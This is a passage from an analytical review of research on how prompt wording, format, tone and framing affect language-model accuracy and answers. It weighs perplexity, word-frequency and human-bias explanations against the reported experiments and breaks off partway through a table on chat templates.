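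The disagreement with Gonen and colleagues about perplexity is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Both tested OPT with 30 billion weights, and these are the rank correlations they report between perplexity and accuracy:

| Task used by Gonen and colleagues | Correlation | Task used by Leidinger and colleagues | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | −0.80 | Whether a text implies a claim (CB) | −0.59 |
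| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | −0.25 | Film reviews (IMDB) | −0.37 |
| News topics (Newspop) | −0.12 | Whether a text implies a claim (RTE) | −0.28 |
| Offensive tweets | −0.05 | School science questions (ARC-Easy) | −0.12 |
| Grammatical sentences (CoLA) | 0.02 | Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.11 |
| Emotions | 0.13 | Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.22 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.22 | | |

Each column has one strong negative correlation and a mixture of weaker ones. One paper supports the familiarity hypothesis and the other rejects it, but on IMDB, the only dataset in both columns, each paper's result goes against its own conclusion. The correlation for the same model on the same reviews can therefore be positive or negative, depending on which prompts the experimenters write.

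Gonen and colleagues get their more favourable results mainly from the largest models and from word translation and antonyms, which Leidinger and colleagues did not test. The prompts Gonen and colleagues use also differ more in content. "What is the most accurate label?" fits the list of topic labels at the end of the prompt better than "What is this piece of news regarding?" does. Because the perplexity covers the whole prompt, including that list, an instruction that leads naturally into the list should have lower perplexity and also explain the task better. The correlation would then partly reflect how clearly a prompt describes the task, not how often people have written it.

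Leidinger and colleagues change a single word or verb form, which avoids much of this problem and brings their design closer to a test of wording sensitivity in the strict sense. But very similar prompts probably differ less in perplexity, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Together, the two papers suggest that perplexity can help to choose among loosely equivalent instructions but predicts little about the effect of a small change in wording.

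### *Adam's Law* and the case for common words

Lu and colleagues go much further, proposing as a general law that among prompts with the same meaning, the one with the higher sentence frequency should work better. Their main evidence comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems.

Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each of the 1,319 test problems 20 times, ten times with "less common, more complex words" and ten times with "more common, simpler words". From each set of 20, they took the rewrites with the lowest and highest sentence frequency. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics then judged whether the original and both rewrites had, might have, or did not have the same meaning. The researchers kept a pair only if all three annotators were sure that the meaning was the same, which left 738 pairs, or 56% of the problems.

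All three main models did better on the common version. The last column gives the difference in accuracy as a number of problems.

| Model | Rare wording | Common wording | Extra problems solved, out of 738 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.55% | 71.54% | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.70% | 68.70% | 59 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 80.49% | 88.75% | 61 |

Lu and colleagues also report that whenever a model solved the rare version of a problem, it solved the common version too. If so, chance cannot explain the difference, because random changes would go in both directions. The result is surprisingly consistent, though, given that changing the prompt template in tests by Hua and colleagues led to gains on some questions and losses on others.

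The advantage was smaller in other tests. On 575 pairs of commonsense questions, the same three models gained 1.7 to 2.3 points. In a test of choosing the right software tool, three models gained 2.6 to 6.1 points, which is only three to seven of the 114 tasks.

When translating out of English, DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with the common wording in 99 of 100 languages on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. This comparison is seriously flawed because the references translate the original sentence, so a rewrite that moves away from the original lowers the score even if the model translates it perfectly. In one example in the paper, the rare version changed "severe child abuse" to "intense child exploitation", which means something different, so an accurate translation of it will not match a reference that mentions abuse.

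A further claim, that frequency correlates strongly with translation quality across unrelated sentences, is not credible as reported. The correlation is exactly 1.0000 for four of the seven languages listed. Hundreds of real sentences would not produce a perfect correlation, but any two points lie on a straight line, so the calculation may have used only two averages.

### Is frequency responsible for the difference?

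The arithmetic result is the strongest evidence so far that common wording helps. But there are several reasons to doubt that frequency in the training text caused the result.

First, Lu and colleagues used a general list of word frequencies, because the makers of most of these models do not release their training text. This may not matter much for individual words, because a word that is rare in one large collection of English is probably rare in others. It matters more for whole phrasings, which the list does not cover. Lu and colleagues also offer a way to correct the frequency estimates, by having the tested model continue a set of stories and counting the words in its output. This brings the estimates closer to the particular model, but the counts reflect how the model writes after post-training, not the text it was pretrained on.

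The paper also leaves unclear how much the arithmetic pairs differ in frequency. Its appendix lists frequencies for a group of 738 pairs, which matches the number of arithmetic problems, but labels the group as machine translation. In that group, the supposedly rare versions tend to have the higher values. This is probably a labelling mistake, but it means readers cannot check the one quantity the law depends on.

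A more basic problem is that GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use words that were both rare and complex. The rare versions averaged grade 6.35 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates reading level from sentence length and syllables per word, while the common versions averaged 4.36. A child who can solve the simpler version might well fail the harder one. Models may struggle with difficult language for much the same reasons, in which case the result would not isolate the effect of how often each word appeared in pretraining.

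Lu and colleagues reply that reading level and frequency are nearly unrelated in their data, with a correlation of −0.08 for the arithmetic problems. This does not answer the objection, because the problems differ a lot in length and vocabulary, and that variation can hide a consistent difference between the two versions of each problem. The relevant comparison is within pairs, where the average difference in reading level is two school grades.

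The paper has a better control for translation. In 144 pairs whose two versions had equally deep grammatical structure, the common version still scored 4.8 BLEU points higher, so complicated grammar doesn't explain the whole gap. Harder vocabulary and changes of meaning still could, and the paper reports no similar comparison for arithmetic.

Changes of meaning are a particular risk in arithmetic because the answer can depend on a single word. In an invented example, "Tom gave away half of his marbles" might become "Tom relinquished a portion of his marbles", and the problem could no longer be solved. The annotators should have caught an error that obvious. But the 8-point gap is only about 60 of the 738 problems, so a modest number of subtler errors in the rare versions could account for much of it.

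The results for Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, are another reason for caution, because model size made little difference. Between the models with 7 billion and 72 billion weights, accuracy rose only from 67.1% to 68.6% on the common versions and from 59.5% to 61.0% on the rare ones. A model ten times larger should do noticeably better on school arithmetic, so something other than ability seems to be limiting the scores. Faulty rewrites cannot be the main reason, since Llama solved 80% of the rare versions and 89% of the common ones. The format of the answers, or the way the experimenters scored them, seems more likely. If a model's answers to rare wordings tend to be in a different format, some of the gap between common and rare versions could come from the scoring.

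The largest Qwen model and the 7-billion-weight one both had a gap of 7.6 points, which also counts against the explanation that models fail on rare wordings because they have not learned the words. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that larger models predict rare words better, so if that explanation were right, the largest model should have had a smaller gap.

Finally, the three models in the main arithmetic test had all been post-trained, which could have given them a preference for plain, common words.

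### What a correlation with frequency says about cause

Two wordings can differ in many ways besides frequency. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) classifies paraphrases by the linguistic changes that produce them, such as a different word or sentence structure. Models trained on these types can rewrite instructions for other tasks, improving performance by an average of 6.4% in writing titles, 6.0% in completing text and 6.3% in summarising. Gains like these would show that something besides familiarity makes a wording effective, but only if the better instructions were no closer to the training text than the originals.

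Even a reliable correlation between how common a phrasing is and how well models perform on it could have several causes. People use some phrasings often because they are clear, and a clear phrasing could help a model regardless of how often it appeared in pretraining. If frequency itself does help, the reason may only be that pretraining included too few examples of the rare words for the model to learn them.

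Testing two models on the same prompts removes some of this ambiguity, because the clarity of each prompt stays the same. Gonen and colleagues compared the ten prompts with the lowest perplexity for OPT-175B with the ten lowest for Bloom. On average across the classification tasks, the two lists shared 7.1 prompts, while the lists of the ten most accurate prompts shared only 3.1. Some of that difference is surely noise, since many prompts have nearly the same accuracy. But if familiarity largely determined which prompts worked best, the accuracy lists should overlap more than this, because mostly the same prompts are familiar to both models.

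Finding no correlation would also be hard to interpret. It would count against the simpler version of the hypothesis but not against the source-mixture account, because none of these experiments recorded which sources use which phrasing.

A better correlational study would count how often phrasings appear in a model's own pretraining text, test the model before post-training, and compare wordings that people find equally easy. Razeghi and colleagues met the first two conditions, but they varied numbers rather than wordings. Even a study that met all three could not rule out that some other property of common phrasings explained the difference in performance. Only experiments that alter the training text could settle that.

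## Do models react to wording as people do?

People's answers also depend on wording, and survey researchers have documented many of the effects. If human phrasing patterns cause wording sensitivity in models, one might expect models and people to be sensitive to the same changes. Researchers can test this without knowing how common a phrasing was in the training text. But the test is weaker than it seems, because a model learns from what many people wrote, not from how one person reacts to two wordings.

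### What the hypothesis predicts

A model could become sensitive to wording by copying people's biases in judgement. If people tend to say yes to "Wouldn't you agree that...?" and their answers end up in the training text, the model should learn to say yes too. It could also copy patterns in who replies to a phrasing and how they reply. A rude question on a forum may get a curt answer, and a misspelled one may attract less careful writers, even if neither would change anyone's opinion.

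Experiments on people assign wordings at random, so every wording reaches the same mix of people. Such an experiment measures

$$\sum_s P(s)\, P(a \mid s, w),$$

where the weight $P(s)$ is the same for every wording, unlike $P(s \mid w)$ in the source-mixture formula.

In the earlier invented example, one source is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. If an experiment drew half its participants from each source, accuracy would be 75% under both wordings, and the researchers would conclude that people are not sensitive to the change. A model trained on the same people's writing would still learn the 18-point gap between the exam-style and casual wordings.

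If typos change models' answers but not people's, that counts against the idea that models copy human judgement, but not against the idea that they copy human replies. A match between models and people is also ambiguous, because it could arise in several ways. Post-training uses people's answers and ratings, which might introduce human biases. The training text probably includes psychology papers that describe the biases. Some rewordings also carry information that any careful reader would use.

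### Survey questions

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, rewrote Pew Research Center opinion questions in five ways that earlier studies had found to shift people's answers. They made the question leading, asked whether to "forbid" something instead of whether to allow it, reversed the answer options, added "don't know", or added or removed a middle option. As controls, they introduced typos and scrambled letters within words. They sampled 50 answers to each question from nine models and checked whether the average shift went in the same direction as in people.

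No model matched people on all five changes. The largest base version of Llama 2, an open model family from Meta, came closest, matching them on four. The table gives average shifts in percentage points for the Llama 2 models. In the first two columns, a positive number means the model shifted in the same direction as people. An asterisk marks a statistically significant shift.

| Model | Leading question | "Forbid" instead of "allow" | Typos in the questions used for the leading-question test |
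|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | +1.9* | −60.4* | −3.9* |
| 13B base | −11.9* | −55.1* | −6.8* |
| 70B base | +7.3* | −42.2* | −2.4 |
| 7B chat | +1.1 | −7.1 | −7.8* |
| 13B chat | +1.9 | −7.3 | −9.2* |
| 70B chat | +11.1* | +4.0 | +2.3 |

The base models' large negative scores in the "forbid" column could come from a preference for the letter A rather than a reaction to wording. People are more willing to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden, and the base models appear to do the opposite. But each score is the share of "B" answers to the original question minus the share of "A" answers to the "forbid" version, so a model that favours the letter A would get a large negative score whatever the question said. Some pairs of questions are also not equivalent. One asks whether it is good for US colleges to accept international students, and its counterpart asks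 whether to forbid colleges from accepting them. Someone who is indifferent could reasonably answer no to both.

The leading-question measure is safer because it compares the share of "A" answers under both wordings. Six of the nine models agreed significantly more often when the question was leading, as people do. However, the rewrites also changed the answer options to "Yes" and "No", so a tendency to answer "Yes" could explain part of this. The 13B base model agreed much less often when the question was leading. This is hard to attribute to shared training text, as are the opposite reactions of the two Flan-T5 models to "excludes" and "lacks".

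The models look least human in their response to typos. Typos changed both 7B models' answers more than the leading question did. The chat models were generally less affected than the base models by changes to the question's wording but more affected by typos and scrambled letters. Where one of these control changes had a significant effect on both a base model and its chat version, the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of 29 cases, and 81% larger on average. If people are resistant to typos, post-training made these models less human in that respect.

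Tjuatja and colleagues did not test any people. They support their claim that typos don't change people's answers by citing research on how people recognise words with misplaced letters, which is about reading rather than answering surveys.

### Giving people and models the same instructions

In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave the same altered instructions to human annotators and five open, post-trained models. The tasks were to rate how offensive comments were and to label the emotion in short texts. Each task had a basic instruction and nine variants, with changes such as typos, capitals, reordered or replaced labels, and added definitions. Each annotator saw only one version of a task's instructions. Every text received ten human answers and 100 answers from each model under each version.

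The researchers measured how far each variant moved the distribution of answers, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average for people doesn't mean they were more sensitive, because two groups of ten would give different answers even with identical instructions. The standard deviation across variants is more informative. It was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. Most variants moved people's answers by about the same amount, as sampling noise would, while the divergence for models ranged from 0.02, for a small change to a conjunction, to 0.57, for a rating scale with different steps.

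Even so, 8 of the 18 variants had a statistically significant effect on people, when chance alone would produce about one. Replacing the emotion labels with synonyms had the largest effect, with a divergence of 0.44 for people and 0.35 to 0.48 for the models. Overall, typos and reversed labels affected people less than models, as the paper's abstract says. But a typo in the labels significantly changed people's answers in the emotion task, and reversing the labels changed their offensiveness ratings. An instruction to be careful significantly changed how people labelled emotions but hardly affected the models.

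Models match people most closely here when labels are replaced, but this is weak evidence about the source of the sensitivity. A label is part of the answer, and synonyms for emotions rarely mean exactly the same thing. Someone who would call a text "angry" may not call it "furious", and a model that has learned the difference between those words should also be less likely to choose "furious".

### When the change adds information

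Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) also found that models and people agree well, in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. They took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment, as in "I won the highest prize, although I lost all my friends on the way." Five people and 11 post-trained models then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall.

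Every model's correlation with people across individual statements was at least 0.52. Adding something positive to a negative statement had more effect on people, and on every model except GPT-4o, than adding something negative to a positive one. Comparing statement by statement is a strength of this design, because a model could match the average human shift while shifting on different statements.

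But losing all one's friends is new information, not a new way of describing the prize, so a reader should take it into account. The correlation shows that models respond to good and bad news much as people do, and this similarity probably comes from human text in some form. It does not show that models respond as people do when the same information is worded differently.

The same limit applies to *The Machine's Internal Clock* (Bao and Srikumar, 2026), which tested whether short stories produce illusions about time. In one pair, a character spends an evening either doing household tasks or watching a ceiling fan. Sixty people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose which evening felt longer to the character. People showed the expected effect in 7 of 10 conditions. The models reproduced all seven effects more strongly, choosing the expected story 17 percentage points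 more often on average.

Most of the effects remained when the researchers removed words that named or evaluated the difference between the stories, so the models were not just reacting to a few cue words. Copying what people write could explain the exaggeration. People often write that boredom makes time drag, and a model that has learned this generalisation may apply it more consistently than a person who imagines a particular evening. The study is only indirect evidence about wording, though, because the two stories describe different events.

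### Equivalent choices with different answers

A stricter test keeps the facts the same. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models from 11 families a voting game in which everyone chooses A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, while those who choose B die unless enough others also choose B.

One version describes the game from the individual's position and states, "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other describes the outcomes for the group, including that everyone survives if more than half choose B. In 20 trials per model for each version, the models chose B 4.3% of the time in the individual version and 68.8% of the time in the group version.

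The incentives are the same except in an exact tie, which the group version does not mention. The group version also never states directly that A is always safe, so the reader has to work it out. In that version, models chose B in 81.1% of trials without a visible reasoning trace and 25.4% of trials with one, which fits the idea that many models missed that A is always safe. This comparison was exploratory, and the two sets of trials may come from different models. Choosing B might also reflect concern for others, which would be easier to act on when the prompt mentions everyone's survival.

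All 11 families moved towards B in the group version. One would expect this if they had learned the reaction from similar human text, but also if the group version simply made A's safety harder to notice. The size of the shift varied, from 0% to 100% for the Mistral models but only from 25% to 35% for the DeepSeek models, where it was not statistically significant. Wang and Zhang suggest that humanlike biases can emerge directly from the training text, but their experiment cannot establish this because they did not give the game to people or compare models before and after post-training.

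In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone should, or should not, take a certain action, varying only the word "not". They counted disagreement with "They should not do it" as endorsement of the action. By this measure, four small open models endorsed the actions 24% of the time with "should" and 77% with "should not".

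When the figures are converted back to plain answers, the small models agreed with "should" 24% of the time and with "should not" 23% of the time. On average, then, adding "not" hardly changed their answers. They seem to be not sensitive enough to a word that reverses the meaning, rather than too sensitive to one that makes no difference. A habit of rejecting any proposal would also produce these numbers, but that would be the opposite of the human tendency to agree.

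The endorsement rate reached 100% for a more complicated negated version, which said that someone should not pursue a goal if it meant taking the action, but Elkins and Chun acknowledge that this version changes more than the negation. Most of the commercial models were steadier. Human coders read a sample of the replies and found that the agree-or-disagree measure overcounts real endorsement by 38%. The coders did not answer the dilemmas themselves, so this study has no human comparison either.

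### Politeness and tone

Rudeness is a good way to test whether models copy how people reply to a phrasing, because it changes the social setting but not the question. In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) put a polite or rude sentence before each of 1,446 multiple-choice questions on six subjects. One very rude prompt began, "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" They ran each version ten times on GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout.

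Models did better with the neutral or polite prompt in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved very rude prompts, and better with the very rude one in 5. Most differences were small, and only three were statistically significant. In philosophy, neutral prompts beat very rude ones by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o mini (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.4) and by 3.2 points for Llama 4 Scout (0.9 to 5.6). Llama also did 1.9 points better with neutral prompts in law. Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for this. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result, but the comparisons are not independent because they share many of the same answers.

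Dobariya and Kumar had reported the opposite in 2025, when GPT-4o answered 84.8% of questions correctly with very rude prompts and 80.8% with very polite ones. That test had only 50 questions, so the gap was equivalent to two questions. In new runs on a 50-question set in February 2026, it was 0.4 points. Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in *Mind Your Tone*, then tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects. These are the differences from a neutral prompt, in percentage points:

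| Model | Very polite | Very rude | Threatening | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | −0.1 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | −2.1 | −4.4 | −11.1 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | +1.7 | −3.9 | −6.7 | −10.4 |

Under threats, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained an average of seven to eight questions out of 570. The gain is statistically significant, and its standardised effect size of 1.6 is large because the average gain is divided by its variation over ten runs of the same questions, which was tiny. The effect is therefore stable for those questions, but the runs don't show whether it would appear on new ones. The losses for GPT-5 nano and Flash Lite are much bigger and harder to dismiss.

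These opposite effects are evidence against the simplest explanation based on human text. If people give worse answers to hostile questions, and all four models learned this from similar text, threats should lower accuracy in all four. But threats lowered the accuracy of one Gemini 2.5 model and slightly raised that of the other, even though both come from the same company and probably learned from similar text.

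The objection is weaker against the broader hypothesis, because post-training could easily hide or reverse a tendency from pretraining, for instance by teaching a model to treat threats as a sign of misuse. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that hostile prompts divert effort to safety checks in GPT-5 nano and trigger more reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though they call this speculative. The results would also fit a small disadvantage for rudeness shared by all the models, like the one Cai and colleagues found in most of their comparisons, plus larger effects specific to each model.

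The prompts in both studies also required the models to reply with only a letter. This makes scoring easy but rules out most of the effects the copied-reply account predicts, such as shorter answers, less explanation or a hostile tone. Neither study measured whether people answer exam questions less accurately after an insult.

### Which sensitivities look human

Models respond most like people when a change alters the prompt's meaning or the available answers, as with an added clause, a different story or replaced labels. Most of these are not strictly changes in wording. When only the wording changes, the bias that models most plausibly share with people is the tendency to agree with leading questions, but this tendency reversed in one of the three Llama 2 base models.

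Typos and label order affect people too, but they generally affect models more. The experiments on tone, negation and the voting game had no human participants, so they don't show whether people would react as the models did. It is also unclear whether Llama 2 reacts to "forbid" as people do, since a preference for the letter A could explain its reaction.

These comparisons only weakly support the idea that wording sensitivity is copied human judgement. Researchers have barely tested whether models copy how people reply to different phrasings. A good test would record how people answer polite, rude and misspelled versions of similar questions in the training text, then check whether a base model's free-form answers differ in the same ways. Using a base model matters because nearly all the models in these comparisons had been through post-training.

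## Are base models already sensitive to wording?

Base models changed their answers when the wording changed in several of the experiments on familiar phrasings and human biases. OPT, for example, was 16 percentage points less accurate on one set of film reviews when the prompt used "might" instead of "may". So at least some models are sensitive to wording before post-training. How general this sensitivity is depends on the kind of change and on whether the two prompts give a base model the same task.

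### Changes of format

The most extensive evidence concerns format. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a task. In a format such as "Passage: ... || Answer: ...", each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text, and a joining string ("||") links the fields. The grammar can change the separators, the joining string, the capitalisation and the numbering of options, but not the descriptor words. If the options change from (A) and (B) to (I) and (II), any mention of them in the instruction changes too. The formats therefore mean the same to a reader, though people would rarely use some of them, such as those with a double colon.

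The researchers sampled ten formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, without changing the worked examples in the prompt. They tested base versions of Llama 2 and Falcon, another open model, along with an instruction-tuned Falcon. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the 13-billion-weight Llama 2. The true spreads are probably larger, because ten formats are a small sample.

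In one task, the model had to identify which of four types of stereotype a passage contained. When Sclar and colleagues scored it by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, it got 4.3% right with "passage:" and "answer:" in the prompt, and 82.6% right without the colons. They also scored tasks by checking whether the model's output began with the right answer. By that method, what appear to be the same two formats scored 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without, so which format did better depended on the scoring.

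Larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning did not remove the spread. In a wider search over 320 formats, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 had a spread of at least 29.2 points on a quarter of the tasks when it was given one worked example, and at least 31.0 points when it was given five.

These results show that base models are sensitive to format, but they give little support to the idea that this sensitivity comes from habits in human text. When one format beat another on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, it did so on the 13-billion-weight version only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. As with "excludes" and "lacks" in Flan-T5, a simple association in the training text should favour the same formats in both sizes. So should a simple effect of tokenisation, since both models split text into the same tokens. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because many formats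 have nearly the same accuracy. Falcon and its instruction-tuned version agreed slightly more often, on 61% of pairs of formats.

The effects of individual changes were also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes to a format, one after the other, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, the share expected if the three accuracies were in random order. If each change had a fixed effect, the share should be closer to half, although noise would also pull it towards a third.

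### Five ways to ask for a capital

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested changes of phrasing on 31 models, of which 19 were base models. Each prompt started with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London." One of five templates followed:

| Template | Text after the false statement |
|---|---|
| Question | "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" |
| Bare | "The capital of Poland is" |
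| Possessive | "Poland's capital is" |
| Learned | "I learned that the capital of Poland is" |
| Of course | "Of course, the capital of Poland is" |

A model can continue with London, which is in the prompt, or with Warsaw, which it may have memorised. For each template, the researchers used 2,000 prompts to measure how often a model favoured the memorised capital. The swing is the difference between the highest and lowest rates among the templates.

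| Models | Stage | Swing in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Base | 6.6 to 16.4 |
| Pythia | Base | 22.6 (160M) to 89.8 (12B) |
| Qwen3-Base | Base | 83.3 (1.7B), 91.5 (8B), 71.5 (14B) |
| Ministral-3 Base | Base | Up to 81.3 (8B) |
| Qwen3 | Post-trained | 92.7 (4B), 94.3 (8B), 95.0 (14B), 93.0 (32B) |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | Post-trained | Up to 67.4 (3B) |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | Post-trained | Up to 82.4 (14B) |

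Post-training cannot explain differences this large in base models. Pythia is the clearest case because its pretraining text, the Pile, dates from before chatbot transcripts were common. Newer base models may have been trained on some.

GPT-2's small swings do not necessarily mean that it is more stable. The smaller versions nearly always followed the false statement under the question template, which suggests that they had little memorised knowledge that a different phrasing could bring out. This explanation works less well for the largest version, GPT-2 XL. Its swing was also no more than 16.4 points, yet models of about its size could complete at least 85% of the capitals correctly without a false statement.

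The "Of course" template pushed models towards the memorised capital in every case where Fouilhé and colleagues report the direction of its effect. With this template, Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion weights favoured the false capital in at most 20% of prompts. Switching from the question template to "Of course" raised the share of prompts in which post-trained Qwen3 models favoured the memorised capital from 0.0% to 95.0% for the model with 14 billion weights, and from 2.1% to 95.2% for the one with 32 billion. For Qwen3-Base, the paper gives the size of the swing but not which templates caused it.

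### Is "of course" a paraphrase?

"Of course" adds no facts, but people write it before something the reader should already know, often when correcting or conceding a point. After a claim that the capital of Poland is London, a sentence that starts "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could well be a correction. "I learned that" more often introduces new information, which might come from the preceding sentence. The question template resembles a reading test, where the expected answer is the one in the passage.

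The human-pattern hypothesis would predict these directions. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens of unrelated text between the false statement and the request, "I learned that" led most Pythia models to favour the false capital almost every time, while "Of course" still led the larger ones to favour the true one. But the human-pattern explanation came after the result, and they did not count what follows "of course" in the Pile. They say it remains unclear which linguistic features cause the differences.

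A careful reader would also take "of course" as a hint about where the answer should come from. The large swings therefore show sensitivity to cues, and perhaps only part of that is wording sensitivity in the strict sense.

The bare and possessive templates are much closer to true paraphrases. In Pythia, the possessive template strongly favoured the memorised capital when it came straight after the false statement. This is possibly because "The capital of Poland is" repeats the start of that statement, which makes it easy for the model to copy the ending too, while "Poland's capital is" breaks the repetition. But with the unrelated text in between, the possessive template had the opposite effect. A fixed link between a phrasing and its usual continuation does not explain this reversal.

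The unrelated text, a passage about plant cells, had large effects even under the question template. With it, the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%, while many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models gave it less often. The effect of a phrasing therefore depends on the rest of the prompt and on the model, so any single prompt is a poor measure of how much a model relies on memory.

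### Frequency and post-training in the same experiment

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested whether models rely more on memory for countries that people mention often. They used a general list of word frequencies to estimate how often each country is mentioned, and 17 of the 31 models clearly fitted the pattern. Under the question template, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia gave the memorised capital in 10.9% of prompts about the least-mentioned tenth of countries and 74.5% of prompts about the most-mentioned tenth.

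The Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters did not show the pattern. Neither did the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-Base, so post-training is not the reason. The researchers suggest that these models may have been trained on enough text to learn even rare facts well, or that the word list may not match their training text.

The 14-billion-weight Qwen3-Base therefore showed no effect from how common the country was, but its results differed by as much as 71.5 points between phrasings. All five phrasings also use ordinary words. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the model reacted to wording only because it had seen too few examples of the countries or the words.

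Post-training reduced reliance on memory in some model families and increased it in others. Averaged over six kinds of fact, such as capitals, book authors and official languages, the rate of memorised answers fell by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 points in Ministral-3 Reasoning, but rose by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. For book authors alone, the rate fell by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 and rose by 61.6 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

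These averages don't test whether post-training changed wording sensitivity, because they don't compare phrasings. When a model gives the memorised capital in 0% of prompts under one template and 95% under another, no single number describes how much it relies on memory. The researchers also gave every model plain text without a chat template. This kept the prompts identical across models, but people don't normally use post-trained models that way.

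### When does the sensitivity appear?

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced how framing affected models' statements about themselves throughout pretraining. The study used 34 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and 32 of the one-billion-weight OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It also used two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B to check the effect of model size.

The test had forty items. Twelve measured the probabilities of particular next words, and ten compared the probabilities of whole sentences, such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today". Eight were chat prompts for the post-trained models only. The remaining ten were questions such as "Are you conscious?", each in five frames with 25 continuations per frame. Text patterns then sorted the continuations into denials, assertions and other classes. These are the shares of denials for the OLMo base model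 after four trillion tokens and for the final assistant, which used its chat template:

| Frame | Example or description | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | "Q: Are you conscious? A:" | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Fiction | A chatbot in a story answers the question | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| Quotation | "The sentence 'I am conscious' was generated by" | 10.4% | 2.4% |
| Third person | The prompt reports that someone asked the model | 31.2% | 30.4% |
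| Negated | "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever. Are you conscious?" | 53.6% | 92.0% |

Before any training, the gap between the frames with the most and fewest denials was 0.4 points in both Pythia-410M and OLMo. By the end of pretraining, it was 44.8 points in Pythia and 43.2 in OLMo. In OLMo, the gap had passed 30 points by about one billion tokens, and it stayed between 31.6 and 50.4 points for the rest of the four trillion tokens of pretraining.

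The checkpoints show that framing affects the content of recognisable answers from early in training, but the starting value of 0.4 does not show that the network was insensitive to wording at the start. A network with random weights produces mostly nonsense, which rarely contains a denial whatever the prompt. Its probabilities might already vary with the frame in ways that this measure cannot detect.

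Much of the gap also comes from differences between the questions in the frames. The quotation frame is about where a sentence came from, so it gives little occasion for a denial. Šekrst therefore treats the bare and negated frames as the strict comparison, since both pose the same question. The gap between them in the OLMo base model was 12.4 points, less than a third of the gap across all five frames. Even these two frames are not exact paraphrases, because the negated frame adds a claim about the model and lacks the "Q:" and "A:" that cue a base model to produce an answer.

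The sorting method is another reason for caution. Any continuation that contains "no" or "I don't" can count as a denial, and those words are more common in dialogue than after "was generated by". Šekrst acknowledges that the levels for base models partly reflect how common such words ordinarily are, and relies only on comparisons between frames and stages. But the frames could change how often the words appear for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

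### What the training text contained

Šekrst also counted phrases in the training text, which few studies of wording do. The phrase "as an AI language model" never appears in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a collection close to OLMo's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the instruction-tuning examples. The rate is about 4,907 per billion in the preference-optimisation data, though this includes the rejected responses.

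In one of the next-word items, the models had to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have". In Dolma, "I don't have access" is about 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings". The OLMo base model gave "access" 96% of the probability shared among six candidate words and "feelings" 0.13%. After instruction tuning, each word had about 24%.

The base model's preference is a good example of the link between phrasing and continuation that the human-pattern hypothesis depends on, and its direction is as expected from the counts. But the counts do not include the first half of the prompt, and the item does not compare two wordings of the same task.

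The results also show that some pretraining text may have little effect on a model's default behaviour. Šekrst had expected OLMo to learn the denial phrase during pretraining, because Dolma contains some chatbot transcripts, but the probability of "feelings" stayed low throughout. The base model did write in the first person as an AI in 765 of its 40,000 continuations over the whole run, and 74% of those were in the fiction frame. It could therefore imitate a chatbot when the prompt was a story about one, as the source-mixture account would predict.

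### What the chat template changes

OLMo's developers released a model after each main stage of post-training, so Šekrst could ask each one the same questions. Šekrst also ran the post-trained models with and without their chat template, which separated the effect of training from the effect of the format. The figures below show how many percentage points more often each model denied an inner life in the negated frame than in the bare one.

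| Stage | Plain text | With chat template |
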